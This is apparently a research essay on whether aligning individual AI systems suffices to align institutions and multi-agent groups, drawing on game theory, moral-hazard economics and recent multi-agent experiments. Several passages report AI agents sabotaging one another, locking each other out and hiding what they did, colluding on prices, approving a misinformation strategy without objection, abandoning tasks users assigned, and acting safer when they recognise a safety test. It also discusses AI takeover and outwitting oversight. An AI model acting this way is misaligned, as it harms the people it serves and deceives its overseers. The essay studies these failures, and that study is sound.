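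LaCroix separates three sources of misalignment. The objective may be wrong, people may lack the information to check what the system does, or the system may serve some people at the expense of others. Fixing one does not necessarily improve the others. A model that predicts loan defaults can have exactly the right objective and still mislead the bank if nobody can verify its estimates. The problems can also make each other worse. In predictive policing, LaCroix argues, biased arrest records measure crime poorly and hide what is going wrong, while the communities most affected have the least power to correct the system. Großmann describes a related result from Ensign and colleagues (2018). If police record more crime wherever they patrol, and a program sends more patrols wherever they have recorded more crime, the program can keep sending police to the same area. This can happen even if police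 record crime accurately wherever they go.

These examples show that interactions exist, but not that they are strong everywhere. If the bank's document agent misreads payslips, someone can correct it without reforming the bank. Where the interactions are strong, they are also a reason to doubt the approach of reformers who work on bonuses and boards and assume that the software will follow its instructions. So the premise is a reason to consider the whole without neglecting the AI system.

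### Is one interface far more dangerous than the rest?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, rejected the group's whole approach. He argued that the interface between AI developers and one AI system is far harder to get right than any other, far more lethal, and different in kind. If a company builds a superhuman AI system that kills everyone, it makes no difference how well aligned the company was. Yudkowsky thought nobody had a reasonable plan to prevent this.

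He accepted that other interfaces could also be deadly. For example, an employee might sell a laboratory's code to China, which might then destroy the world with it. But he argued that keeping secrets and building a safe superhuman mind take different skills, so progress on one does not help with the other. He thought the same of politics. In his view, governments had no idea what was going on and were so unlikely to be won over that a team with a workable technical plan would do best to ignore them and carry on.

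Yudkowsky also suspected that broad programmes attract the wrong people. In his view, those who understand the technical problem stay fairly quiet because they don't know how to solve it. Others choose something that looks easier, such as getting people in a laboratory to cooperate, and then draw a diagram connecting it to the hard problem. But he saw some possible value in governance work. It could not succeed without a technical solution, but it might leave the world better prepared to use one if it unexpectedly appeared.

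Kulveit replied that they really disagreed about how suddenly things would change. Yudkowsky, as Kulveit understood him, divided AI systems into those too weak to help with alignment and those strong enough to kill everyone. Kulveit expected mostly gradual change, which had several consequences:

- Developers with good tools for inspecting and supervising AI systems could notice trouble and slow down.
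- Politics and everyday life would become strange well before superintelligence arrived, so it was a mistake to plan as if governments would still be much like today's.
- Nobody would get a decisive lead. Even the most powerful AI system would be much weaker than the rest of the world, which would fight back against a takeover.

In such a world, one well-aligned system could not settle politics for everyone, and people would have to align a whole ecosystem of AI systems and institutions. Kulveit granted that Yudkowsky's way of thinking was very good for finding problems, and said he would be much more pessimistic about his own work if he thought the same way.

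Other commenters doubted that gradual change was the crux. One shared Yudkowsky's reaction and guessed that Yudkowsky did not see it as the crux either. Another said that Kulveit had combined separate claims, including that AI will improve slowly and that some models will be strong enough to help with alignment but too weak to threaten humanity. Kulveit needs the second claim, and gradual change does not guarantee it. If ability rises smoothly from 0 to 100, and an AI system can do valuable alignment research at 60 but becomes deadly at 70, developers have some time to use it. If it becomes deadly at 60 and can do that research only at 70, they don't have that time, even though progress is smooth.

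In a follow-up post on *continuity assumptions*, Kulveit agreed that gradual change in one respect need not mean gradual change in another, but thought that in practice the assumptions tend to go together. He doubted that arguing would settle the matter, since people's intuitions about it seem to come more from how they do mathematics than from observation. He also suggested that gradual change would connect the technical problem to politics. If AI systems do much of the alignment research at companies like OpenAI, and the public knows how much depends on it, governments and others will surely try to influence that research.

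Kulveit was right that politics would change. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI reported that policymakers and the public had been more receptive to warnings about extinction than it had expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader opened by asking attendees how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. This counts against Yudkowsky's view that governments were a lost cause. It doesn't refute his main claim, because a warning about superhuman systems can be correct even if weaker systems have improved gradually and killed nobody.

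One defender of the Prague group gave a reason for its approach that does not depend on the pace of change. People have only a vague idea of what aligning AI should achieve, beyond not losing right away. Humanity might approve of every step in a long series of changes and still end up with values that people today would find repugnant. Researchers who look only at the developers and their AI system are unlikely to notice this failure.

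### Could an aligned superintelligence fix our institutions?

Some people accept that institutions matter but would leave them until later. As Forethought describes their argument, if superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over and nothing we did about institutions will matter. If it is aligned, we can use it to repair them. They conclude that alignment is the only thing worth working on now.

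Forethought agrees with this reasoning in some cases. Searching for new drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it much faster. But some problems will arise before superintelligence arrives. A small group might use weaker AI to take control of a country or an AI company. The group would then also control any superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power.

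Other opportunities disappear once it is clear who has won. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence. Each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and wealth to a 20% chance of all of it, so both have a reason to promise now that the winner will share. After the race, the winner no longer has that reason. Institutions are also slow to change. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and the politicians and chief executives in charge when superintelligence arrives may have got their jobs years earlier.

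Raymond Douglas raised a different difficulty in the discussion about the Federal Reserve. If people aligned an AI system to do the Fed's job instead of aligning the Fed itself, they would still have to choose what to align that system with. Douglas argued that choosing an institution would bring back the same problem, and that choosing some combination of everyone's preferences, perhaps along with what is good, would pose a different hard problem.

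Superintelligent help can still be useful, since a problem that returns may be easier to solve. Forethought suggests, for example, that AI negotiators could learn both sides' secrets, work out a deal and then forget everything except the deal. But somebody has to tell the AI to fix the institutions, and the result depends on who that is. If the bank's owners ask an aligned superintelligence to reform the bank, they will get a bank that serves its owners better. The borrowers will benefit only if the owners want them to, or if a law or higher authority requires it.

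Douglas would rather start with institutions. He thinks AI could help societies reason, coordinate and steer their institutions so much better that they would stop creating threats to their own existence and could put off the alignment problem for as long as necessary. He thinks this may deserve higher priority than technical alignment. One commenter compared this to the internet, which someone in 1980 might have expected to greatly improve coordination and decision-making, but which made some things better and others worse. Douglas agreed that today's AI would, by default, have similarly mixed effects. He thought the plan would be very hard, but not obviously harder than aligning powerful AI. It also fails if AI advances too quickly, and he warned that the easy way to make a society coherent is dictatorship.

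### What matters most and what comes first

In a discussion of Critch's work, Vanessa Kosoy distinguished atomic alignment, which means aligning one AI system with one user, from social alignment, which means aligning all AI systems taken together with society. Either could fall behind as AI becomes more capable:

- If atomic alignment falls behind, powerful AI serves no one, and the future contains almost nothing that people value.
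- If atomic alignment keeps up but social alignment does not, AI serves a small part of the population. This minority may gain absolute power and abuse it, or factions may go to war.
- If both keep up, AI serves humanity as a whole.

Kosoy thought the last outcome was the best and the first probably the worst, although one can imagine a tyranny worse than extinction. On this view a good future needs social alignment, but people shouldn't necessarily work on it first. Kosoy thought the order depended on how fast each kind of alignment would progress anyway, how hard each is, whether one has to wait for the other, and how bad rule by a minority would be for everyone else. Kosoy was therefore less convinced than Critch that social alignment should be the main focus.

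Critch replied that giving everyone a loyal AI system does not automatically make society healthier and might even hasten its destruction. He wanted developers to build systems that are transparent and visibly fair, so that they fit into society from the start. Another participant asked why a minority that already had power would use any social alignment technique that researchers invented. This concern is a good reason to limit such power early, but it also suggests that much of the work is political.

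Kosoy's list leaves out a possibility: institutions might hold back AI's capabilities until atomic alignment catches up. MIRI now puts its main effort into this. In its 2024 update, MIRI ranked policy and public communication above research. It had not decided that alignment was easier than it used to think. It had become more pessimistic, and expected technical research to succeed only if governments bought it more time. (One staff member dissented and wanted to keep a substantial focus on research, where she thought MIRI had more to offer.)

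The treaty that MIRI proposes would begin with the United States and China. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. About 30 models had already exceeded ten times that limit by 2025. Countries would also have to move any group of AI chips worth about $500,000 or more into monitored facilities. Researchers would use the delay to learn how to design superhuman AI safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) write that they believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

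So the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded still regards the technical problem as extremely hard, but works first on governments. Someone who cares most about institutions could just as consistently work first on software. For example, a regulator concerned only with the bank's borrowers might test the pricing agent first if that takes a month and changing how the bank pays its managers takes five years.

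## Is aligning the whole strictly harder?

The claim that aligning a composite is strictly harder than aligning an AI system can mean at least three things:

- A general method for aligning composites would also align a single AI system, but a general method for single systems would not be enough for composites.
- A composite is aligned only if every AI system in it is aligned and other conditions hold as well.
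- Aligning a composite takes more effort, or getting it wrong is more dangerous.

The claim about methods is correct, but the claim about members is false, because organisations can behave well even with some disloyal members. Whether composites take more effort to align or are more dangerous depends on which composite and which AI system we compare, and the answer may change as AI becomes more capable.

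### One system as a group of one

Computer scientists often compare two problems by asking whether a method for one would also solve the other. A program that can sort any list of numbers can also find the smallest number in it, so sorting is at least as hard as finding the smallest. Similarly, we can treat a single AI system as a composite with one member, so anyone who could align every possible composite could also align that system. Aligning composites in general is therefore at least as hard as aligning a single system.

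This stretches the definition of a composite, whose members jointly do things that none of them does alone, but it is no worse than allowing a set with one element. The argument depends more on the word "general", because many of the methods that keep real organisations honest need at least two members. A bank can have a second officer check each loan, for example, but that doesn't help someone with a single AI system and nothing to check it with. The argument therefore applies only to a method that works on every composite, and nobody has such a method.

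It also shows only that composites are at least as hard. To show that they are strictly harder, we have to show that being able to align a single system isn't enough to align a composite. With lists, the simpler ability is enough, because someone who can only find the smallest number can still sort a list by repeatedly finding and removing it. If composites worked like this, the bank could align its AI agents one at a time until the whole bank was aligned. Two small models show how this can go wrong.

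### Two loyal agents

Suppose two managers run branches of the same bank, and each has an AI agent that serves only that manager. Head office has asked the branches to warn each other about suspicious applicants. Preparing a warning takes time and mostly helps the other branch. The table gives the value of each result to manager A and then to manager B.

| | B's agent shares warnings | B's agent keeps quiet |
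|---|---|---|
| A's agent shares warnings | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A's agent keeps quiet | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B's agent shares, manager A gets 5 if A's agent keeps quiet and 3 if it shares. If B's agent keeps quiet, manager A gets 1 if A's agent also keeps quiet and nothing if it shares. Keeping quiet is therefore better for manager A whatever B's agent does, and the same is true for manager B. Two loyal and competent agents will both keep quiet, so each manager gets 1, although each would have had 3 if both agents had shared.

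Training the agents to serve their managers better would not help, since neither agent has made a mistake. The numbers already reflect everything the managers care about, including the bank. If the managers cared enough about the bank, the numbers would be different and there might be no dilemma.

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) studied such situations in general. They distinguished problems of control, in which an agent fails to act for its principal, from problems of cooperation, in which the agents fail to work well together. They proved that cooperation can fail almost completely even when control is perfect. They measured the average loss as a share of the gap between everyone getting their favourite result and everyone getting their least favourite. The branch managers lose 2 points each out of a possible 5, or 40%. Suppose instead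 that each manager gets 99 if both agents share and 1 if both keep quiet, while an agent that keeps quiet alone gets 100 for its manager and leaves the other with nothing. The agents would still keep quiet, and the managers would lose 98%. Other payoffs can bring the loss as close to 100% as one likes.

Sourbut and colleagues also constructed games with many possible actions in which nearly everything is lost even though the agents' preferences are almost identical. In simulations with random games, the principals did better as each of four things increased: the agents' loyalty, their individual competence, the similarity of their aims and their ability to work together. Of these, single-system alignment deals directly only with loyalty.

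Clever agents might escape the dilemma, for instance by signing a binding contract or showing each other their code. Similarly, Sourbut and colleagues argue in a footnote that there is nothing to do but defect in a true prisoner's dilemma, and that agents better at cooperating would not have ended up in one. That may well be true of very capable agents, but they would need the ability to make and trust such a deal in addition to loyalty to their own managers, and no agent can supply that ability alone. Head office could also change the game by giving a bonus worth 3 points to any manager whose agent shares, which would make sharing the better choice in every case.

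### Two officers who share what they earn

A similar failure can occur in a team with no AI. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analysed teams whose members share what they produce. Moral hazard is the temptation to take less care or make less effort when other people bear some of the consequences. In the basic model, nobody can see how hard anyone else works, only how much the team produces.

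Suppose two loan officers put in efforts e₁ and e₂, earn a joint income of e₁ + e₂ and split it equally. Effort e costs an officer e²/2, so each extra bit of work is more tiring than the last. The surplus, which is the income minus both costs, is largest when each officer's effort is 1. Their income is then 2, each officer's cost is 1/2 and the surplus is 1.

But an officer who works harder gets only half of the extra income and bears all of the extra cost. Officer 1 is left with (e₁ + e₂)/2 − e₁²/2, which is largest when e₁ is 1/2, whatever the other officer does. If both choose 1/2, together they bring in 1, bear a cost of 1/8 each and have a total surplus of 0.75. Neither can gain by working harder alone, although both would gain if they did so together.

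No rule for dividing the income between the officers can solve this. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes that fills the gaps in Holmstrom's proof, explains why. Suppose both officers are working at 1 and one of them cuts back to 0.9. That officer saves 0.095 in effort, and the income falls by 0.1. To deter this, the rule has to cut the slacker's pay by at least 0.095. Since nobody knows who slacked, it has to cut both officers' pay by that much, for a total of 0.19. But if the officers always divide exactly what comes in, their total pay falls by only 0.1. With ten officers, the cuts would have to total 0.95, but total pay would still fall by only 0.1.

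An outside owner who can keep part of the income solves this problem. The owner could promise each officer 0.9 if together they bring in at least 2, and nothing if they bring in less. If one officer's effort is 1, the other does best by matching it, and gains 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The owner keeps 0.2. Holmstrom saw this as an advantage of firms with outside owners over partnerships, whose members share all the income. According to VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*, the economists Alchian and Demsetz had argued in 1972 that firms exist so that somebody can monitor the workers. In Holmstrom's model, shareholders are useful even if they monitor nobody, because they can take the money that the team must not receive.

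This arrangement has its own problems. If each officer expects the other to do nothing, both will do nothing, since reaching the target alone takes more effort than the pay is worth. If the income also depends on luck, two hard-working officers may get nothing, and VoxEU notes that such a harsh penalty then no longer works. The owner also has a reason to make the officers fall just short of the target, because the owner keeps all of the income if they bring in 1.99 but only 0.2 if they reach the target. Using an outside owner to align the team therefore means the owner has to be aligned too.

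Teams can sometimes do without an outsider. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that if the members dislike risk, a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them when results are poor, can in some cases get the right effort from them while still paying out everything the team produces. *Joint Production in Teams* found that paying out everything can also work if there are enough separate measures of what the team produces. By its formula, two officers who each make one kind of effort would generally need three measures, such as the number of loans, the share repaid and the number of complaints.

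The theorem also assumes that each member cares only about their own pay and effort. If each officer gave the other's gains half as much weight as their own, both would choose an effort of 0.75. With equal weight, both would choose 1, and equal shares would work perfectly. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) had already examined how to get members of an organisation to behave as if they were a team, which for economists at the time meant a group with a single shared goal. Developers can try to train AI agents to care about others' gains in this way.

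Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether current models behave like Holmstrom's selfish workers. A model could keep a sure reward, or give it up and pay a fee to discover a hidden danger to another agent. Malenfant varied the fee and the model's share of the reward for the team's success, and calculated the point at which paying stopped being worthwhile for the model itself. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this calculation closely, always paying when it would end up slightly better off and never when it would end up slightly worse off. Claude Opus 4.8 changed its behaviour near the predicted point but still paid in 46.3% of the cases where it stood to lose. Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of those cases, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. In their explanations, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

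That does not make Fable 5 a dependable teammate. In this test, the other agents followed a script, so the team was certain to succeed if the model paid. When the agents had to do the whole task themselves, including passing on the warning and acting on it, Fable 5 paid a modest fee for the information in only 5.6% of cases. Even with no fee, it sought the information only 55.6% of the time, and its teams never succeeded.

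Aligning AI agents one at a time may sometimes be enough when they all work for one principal and each is aligned with the whole team's goal. But a general method for single systems would have to work for every composite, and it fails when loyal agents serve people with conflicting interests.

### Does every member have to be aligned?

If a composite were aligned only when all its AI systems were aligned and further conditions held, aligning it would include aligning each system. The part about further conditions is right, since the branch agents show that aligned members are not sufficient. Großmann expects the alignment problem to return at every level of organisation, but concedes that none of the experiments cited for this first showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. One of those experiments is the AI consultancy of Shen and colleagues, who concluded that alignment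 "does not compose by default".

The other half, that aligned members are necessary, is wrong. Suppose one of the bank's loan officers takes bribes. If every loan also needs the signature of an honest colleague who has checked the file, the bank can still lend properly. Organisations have audits and divide duties between departments because they expect some members to be careless or dishonest.

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) recommends the same approach for AI agents. In Waites's document-writing system, one agent drafts a text, a second checks its claims against the sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources. The software enforces this restriction, whereas a bank has to rely on its traders and advisers to obey a rule against sharing information. Over 474 tasks, the checking agent classed 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. The system completed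 69% of the tasks, after an average of 4.3 rounds of revision. When Waites gave it the impossible task of writing a literature review from raw search transcripts, it made things up at first, but over five rounds it moved towards refusing and proposing alternatives without being told to.

These observations come from a working system, not a controlled experiment, so they do not show how much the division of roles contributed. All the agents ran on one family of models, and the system wrote the paper about itself under human direction. The drafting agent was also unreliable, not disloyal. A checker that catches nine out of ten careless errors may catch no deliberate ones if the drafter has learned what the checker misses.

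Principals can even be better off when members are not fully loyal to them. Suppose each branch agent gave equal weight to both managers. If the other agent shared, the managers' total would be 6 if this agent shared and 5 if it kept quiet. If the other agent kept quiet, the total would be 5 if this agent shared and 2 if it kept quiet. Both agents would therefore share, and each manager would get 3, compared with 1 when the agents are perfectly loyal.

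A composite can tolerate only so many bad members. Requiring two signatures doesn't help if both officers take bribes. Checks also fail if one member is so capable that the others cannot stop it. If an AI system could outwit every person and program in the bank, no arrangement of the bank would be safe unless that system was aligned. Yudkowsky worries about this situation, and the claim about members is nearly true there. But the claim poorly describes a bank with three AI agents that each do a narrow job under supervision.

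### Which takes more work, and which is more dangerous?

Aligning a whole group includes aligning its AI systems, but it can be only slightly harder. Aligning a bank might take five years of work on its AI systems and an afternoon on its bonuses, or the other way round, and in both cases aligning the bank would be strictly harder than aligning its AI systems alone. Some people expect that once we can align a powerful AI system with one person, extending this to a group will be comparatively easy. Others think the extension will be the harder part, because the members of the group want incompatible things.

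Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view that people will extend alignment from a single AI system to groups of humans and AI systems by ordinary, non-technical means, but they would not rely on it. They cite the Montreal Protocol and the Internet Engineering Task Force, a community with no formal hierarchy that developed and governs the internet's basic protocols.

It may be more useful to compare an AI system with an institution made up mostly of people. Researchers have several tools for AI systems that nobody has for institutions:

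- They can copy an AI system and run it thousands of times in invented situations, changing one detail at a time. Nobody can copy a bank to see how it would behave in a financial crisis.
- They can inspect its internals. Every number inside a model is open to them, even if they understand only part of what the numbers do. An auditor can read a manager's emails but not the manager's brain.
- They can train it by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly makes small changes to a model's internal numbers in whatever direction improves its score. An institution has no such dials. A small change to a bonus scheme may do nothing or have a large effect that nobody foresaw, and there are ethical limits on what reformers may do to the staff.
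- They can design a new AI system without having to displace an old one. Powerful institutions already exist, and the people who benefit from them resist reform.

These advantages are limited. Großmann cites a proof that no finite number of tests can, in general, certify a system for every situation it might meet. Another study found that models trained on descriptions of safety tests refuse harmful requests more often during such tests, which makes them look safer than they are. Starting afresh also means starting without experience. And companies and customers soon come to depend on an AI system and resist changes to it.

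An experiment by Malenfant shows both the trouble with training and the value of copying. An automatic method rewrote the instructions for the model Muse Spark 1.1 to improve its team's score. The success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of cases in which the agents sought the hidden information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. They had learned to guess, which worked because the option that looked best in these tasks was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant ran the same instructions on tasks without this pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when the option that looked worst was the dangerous one, it fell to zero. A bank's owners could not rerun last year's loans with one thing changed, so they might have trusted a similar success.

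People also give a composite some protection that a lone AI system lacks. A loan officer can refuse an order, resign or go to a newspaper. AI systems can refuse too, but copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, while two officers may notice different things. Most officers also know that it is wrong to cheat a confused widow, even if no manual mentions it. A bank has to preserve the values its staff already have, whereas developers have to get such values into an AI system in the first place. The bank can still fail to preserve them, because a group can reach a decision that all its members oppose, as the three workers did with their safety device.

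The slow pace of human decisions also protects society. Critch and Krueger ask readers to imagine that, ten years from now, half of all people can think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance enormously. But if polluting industries sped up most, they might ruin the environment very quickly. More people might also try to seize power. If a regulator took a year to change a rule, the faster people would have had the equivalent of a thousand years to find ways around it. Regulators and journalists have some time to notice what a bank is doing as long as its decisions pass through people.

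How hard a failure is to prevent and how dangerous it would be are separate questions. Aligning a superhuman AI system might take less work than reforming a bank, but failing at it could still be far worse. Which is harder to align also depends a lot on whether we compare an institution with today's AI systems or, as in the Federal Reserve example, with an AI system that has the same powers. Today, a faulty AI agent is usually much easier to correct than the bank that uses it. When AI systems are more capable than people, tests are less trustworthy and failures do more damage, so the AI system may well be harder to correct than the bank.

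### A different idea of success

Aligning a single system and aligning a whole group have different standards of success. The two branch agents were a complete success by the standard of single-system alignment, because each did the best it could for its manager, but anyone responsible for the whole bank would call the result a failure. That person could fix it by changing the managers' bonuses, without changing either agent.

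Someone aligning the whole also has to decide how much each person's interests count. Sourbut and colleagues proved that if agents are loyal, fully competent and cooperate perfectly, they will reach a result that can't be improved for one principal without making it worse for another. There may be many such results. If the branches can divide a gain of 6, an even split and a split of 5 and 1 both qualify. The agents may settle on a split that weights the managers' interests quite differently than the bank would.

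Even a target that everyone has agreed on may change. Single-system alignment takes the principal's wishes as given, but AI systems can change the wishes by which people later judge them. Großmann calls this performative target shift. For example, borrowers who get used to instant refusals without reasons may stop expecting reasons. A bank that never gives any would then seem better aligned than before, although it had not changed. Großmann favours defining alignment as a continuing process between people and AI systems. By that standard, the bank would have to keep asking borrowers what they want from it and find out whether its own software had changed their answers.

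## Do aligned parts make an aligned whole in practice?

The example of the two branch agents illustrates how loyal AI systems can produce a result that neither of their principals wants, but it was invented, and the principals' interests conflicted. Researchers have also tested real AI agents in groups, including groups whose members all work for one client. In several experiments, a model that behaved well alone behaved worse in a group. The size of this effect varies greatly between models, and some models don't show it.

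### An AI consultancy and a software team

Shen and colleagues compared groups of AI agents with a single agent running on the same model, which was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in the main experiments. Since the model was the same, any difference had to come from how the work was organised. Both got the same 12 tasks, ten of which were requests for business proposals based on major US federal enforcement cases. The client in each task asked for something ordinary, such as higher profits or lower costs, but the most profitable way to get it was harmful. The single agent saw a list of the consultancy's job titles and simulated a discussion among those roles before writing its proposal, so it could consider the same points of view as the group.

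The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager agent divided the work among programming agents. One task was to write a program that recommends 50 news articles that get as many views as possible. The researchers had arranged the data so that false stories tended to attract more views than true ones. The other task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so a program could save money by missing cases.

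Every result got a business score and an ethics score, both from 0 to 1. For the software, the researchers ran the finished programs on new data and measured either views and false stories or costs and missed cases, depending on the task. For the proposals, an AI judge used a marking scheme from consulting competitions for the business score and one adapted from Claude's constitution for the ethics score. "Ethics" in this study means roughly what Anthropic trains its models to do, and Shen and colleagues do not claim to measure more. They ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

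On average, the groups did better at business and worse at ethics than single agents. The regional bank's request for more profitable loans produced one of the largest differences. According to Shen and colleagues, the single agent scored 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business, because it objected that the most profitable plan would be predatory lending and proposed programmes to improve customers' financial health. The consultancy scored 0.35 for ethics and 0.8 for business. It proposed finding customers in low-income areas, selling them 18-month loans and automatically offering to refinance those loans, and it included a plan to avoid close scrutiny from regulators.

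The consultancy gave the bank much more of what the bank had asked for than the single agent did, so its direct alignment was arguably better, but it failed the borrowers. A lawsuit could also make the outcome worse for the bank. Countrywide, for example, paid $335 million in a settlement.

Refusals accounted for only about a fifth of the single agent's lead in ethics. An agent that refuses to help gets a perfect ethics score because it does no harm, and single agents refused more often than groups did. If some agents in a group refused, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal without them. When Shen and colleagues removed all the refusals, the single agent's lead shrank from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the judge's original scale from 1 to 7. In the task about selling painkillers, for instance, single agents that did write a proposal averaged 5.16 and groups averaged 3.42.

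The AI judge might also have been rewarding cautious language. To check, the researchers asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if the client carried them out, without telling the raters which proposals came from groups. Single agents' proposals averaged 0.72 and groups' proposals 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the AI judge. The raters agreed only moderately with the judge about individual proposals (a rank correlation of 0.57), and they were crowdworkers, not experts in ethics. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that it exists for Opus 4.1.

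### How a concern gets lost

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to see what had gone wrong and found two main problems. One was that dividing up the work narrowed what each agent considered. A single agent saw the whole plan and always discussed its ethics. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles also raised concerns, but those told to search the web or project the finances simply did so. The software team tended to lose limits, including ethical ones, that nobody had written into the instructions for a particular piece of work. On the news task, the single agent combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters, in 30 of 50 attempts, while the team relied on a language model alone in 37 of 50.

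The same could happen in the bank. A pricing agent given only a risk score and a profit target can't detect that the highest rates all go to one neighbourhood.

The other problem was that concerns did not spread. When agents in the consultancy raised ethical objections by email, their colleagues did not reply and then left them out of later emails. In the software team, agents were too willing to approve each other's work, often after only running the existing tests. During one attempt at the news task, an agent worked out a strategy that would recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced program, but it approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues compare this to what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which people do less because they assume somebody else will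 act. This explanation comes from reading transcripts, so it is less certain than the scores.

Bad organisational design was probably not the cause. The researchers built 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents, different mixtures of specialists and generalists, and structures ranging from flat to hierarchical. These changes made little difference, and the number of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more.

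When the researchers gave such instructions to every agent, single agents often refused to write the business proposals. In the sepsis task, single agents would not discharge patients in life-threatening ways even when explicitly allowed to act unethically, whereas teams were more willing to put costs first. Dividing a task can therefore make a model less likely to resist bad orders, as well as less likely to notice a problem.

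### Newer models and other companies' models

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had specifically tested for safety as an agent. The table gives the ethics gap, which is how much lower the groups scored than the single agent on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Tasks | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten business proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
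| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With the newer model, the ethics gap between groups and single agents nearly closed for the proposals and for sepsis, almost entirely because the groups improved. In the news task, the newer model raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams equally, by 0.21, so the teams were as far behind as before. The groups' business advantage mostly disappeared along with the ethics gap, falling from 0.55 to 0.06 for the proposals. Groups running on Opus 4.5 still occasionally wrote very unethical proposals, for example when the client wanted to influence opinion before an election.

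These results weaken the case for treating the alignment of groups as a separate problem, because a better model removed most of the gap in two of the three settings. They also suggest that Opus 4.1 was less well aligned than it looked. Its good behaviour seems to have depended on seeing the whole problem at once, which testing it as a single agent could not reveal. But tests of single agents also did not predict that the gap would persist in the news task, so finding out how a group behaves still requires testing the group.

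The researchers found no consistent gap between single agents and groups in OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even on its own, so its groups had little room to score lower. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, and its groups were worse at business than the single agent. Shen and colleagues also wrote a marking scheme based on OpenAI's Model Spec, because Claude's constitution is not a fair standard for another company's models. By that standard, single agents and groups differed in only some of the tasks, including the bank's loans. The gap may therefore appear only in models that behave well alone and can work together, but behave worse when they divide the work.

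### Agents that think alike

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that copies of one model can make very similar choices. In one experiment, 30 agents began work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 chose the same name for their code branch. In a writers' workshop where agents could write about anything, several called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

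This does more harm when agents share something scarce. In another experiment, agents had to get their jobs through a computer system with limited capacity. Each set up a program that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. One agent doing this would have been a minor problem, but because they all did it, almost none of them got anything done. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, since they will have different histories and run on different companies' models.

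Groups can also develop preferences that their members lack. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction in a simple coordination game could amplify the models' biases, override them or create new ones. Adding more agents may not help. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that agents in larger groups followed the majority as strongly as those in smaller groups, or slightly more so, while the model's own leaning tended to have less influence.

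In other cases the agents cooperated when they should have competed. Anthropic set up a market with three to eight AI sellers, gave them all the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profits. Sellers of the same product would normally undercut each other until the price was close to the wholesale price. When the agents could send private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not, they watched the public price list and matched each other's prices to the penny.

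Each seller served its own principal well but harmed the customers. The two branch agents did badly because they could not cooperate, whereas here the sellers' ability to cooperate caused the harm. Whether cooperation among AI agents is good depends partly on who is outside the group.

A group can also fail when all its members want the right answer. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts everyone knew favoured the worse option, while facts only one agent knew favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups using the other models 17% to 36% of the time. Human groups have the same weakness. They talk about what everybody knows, and someone with an awkward fact doesn't mention it or soon gives up.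 If the bank's document agent is the only one that knows an applicant's employer is about to close, the bank may grant the loan anyway.

Making the agents trust each other more would not be enough, because an agent that believes every colleague with surprising news will do well at the hiring task but badly when a colleague lies. In a related test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The more often that scout lied, the worse the Sonnet models did, falling to 62% accuracy. Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% because it was better at noticing contradictions between the reports.

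Anthropic also tested what happens when agents have incompatible instructions. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, shut each other out of the system and sometimes disguised what they were doing. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although the agents sometimes locked each other out first.

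A sensible employee in this position would ask the boss which language the company wanted, and some agents did eventually ask for a human to step in. But agents can also settle a conflict in a way that fails a principal. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers dropped the tasks their users had given them. This result would please someone who wanted one working program, but two of the three agents had failed by the standard of single-system alignment.

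### Cheating that spreads

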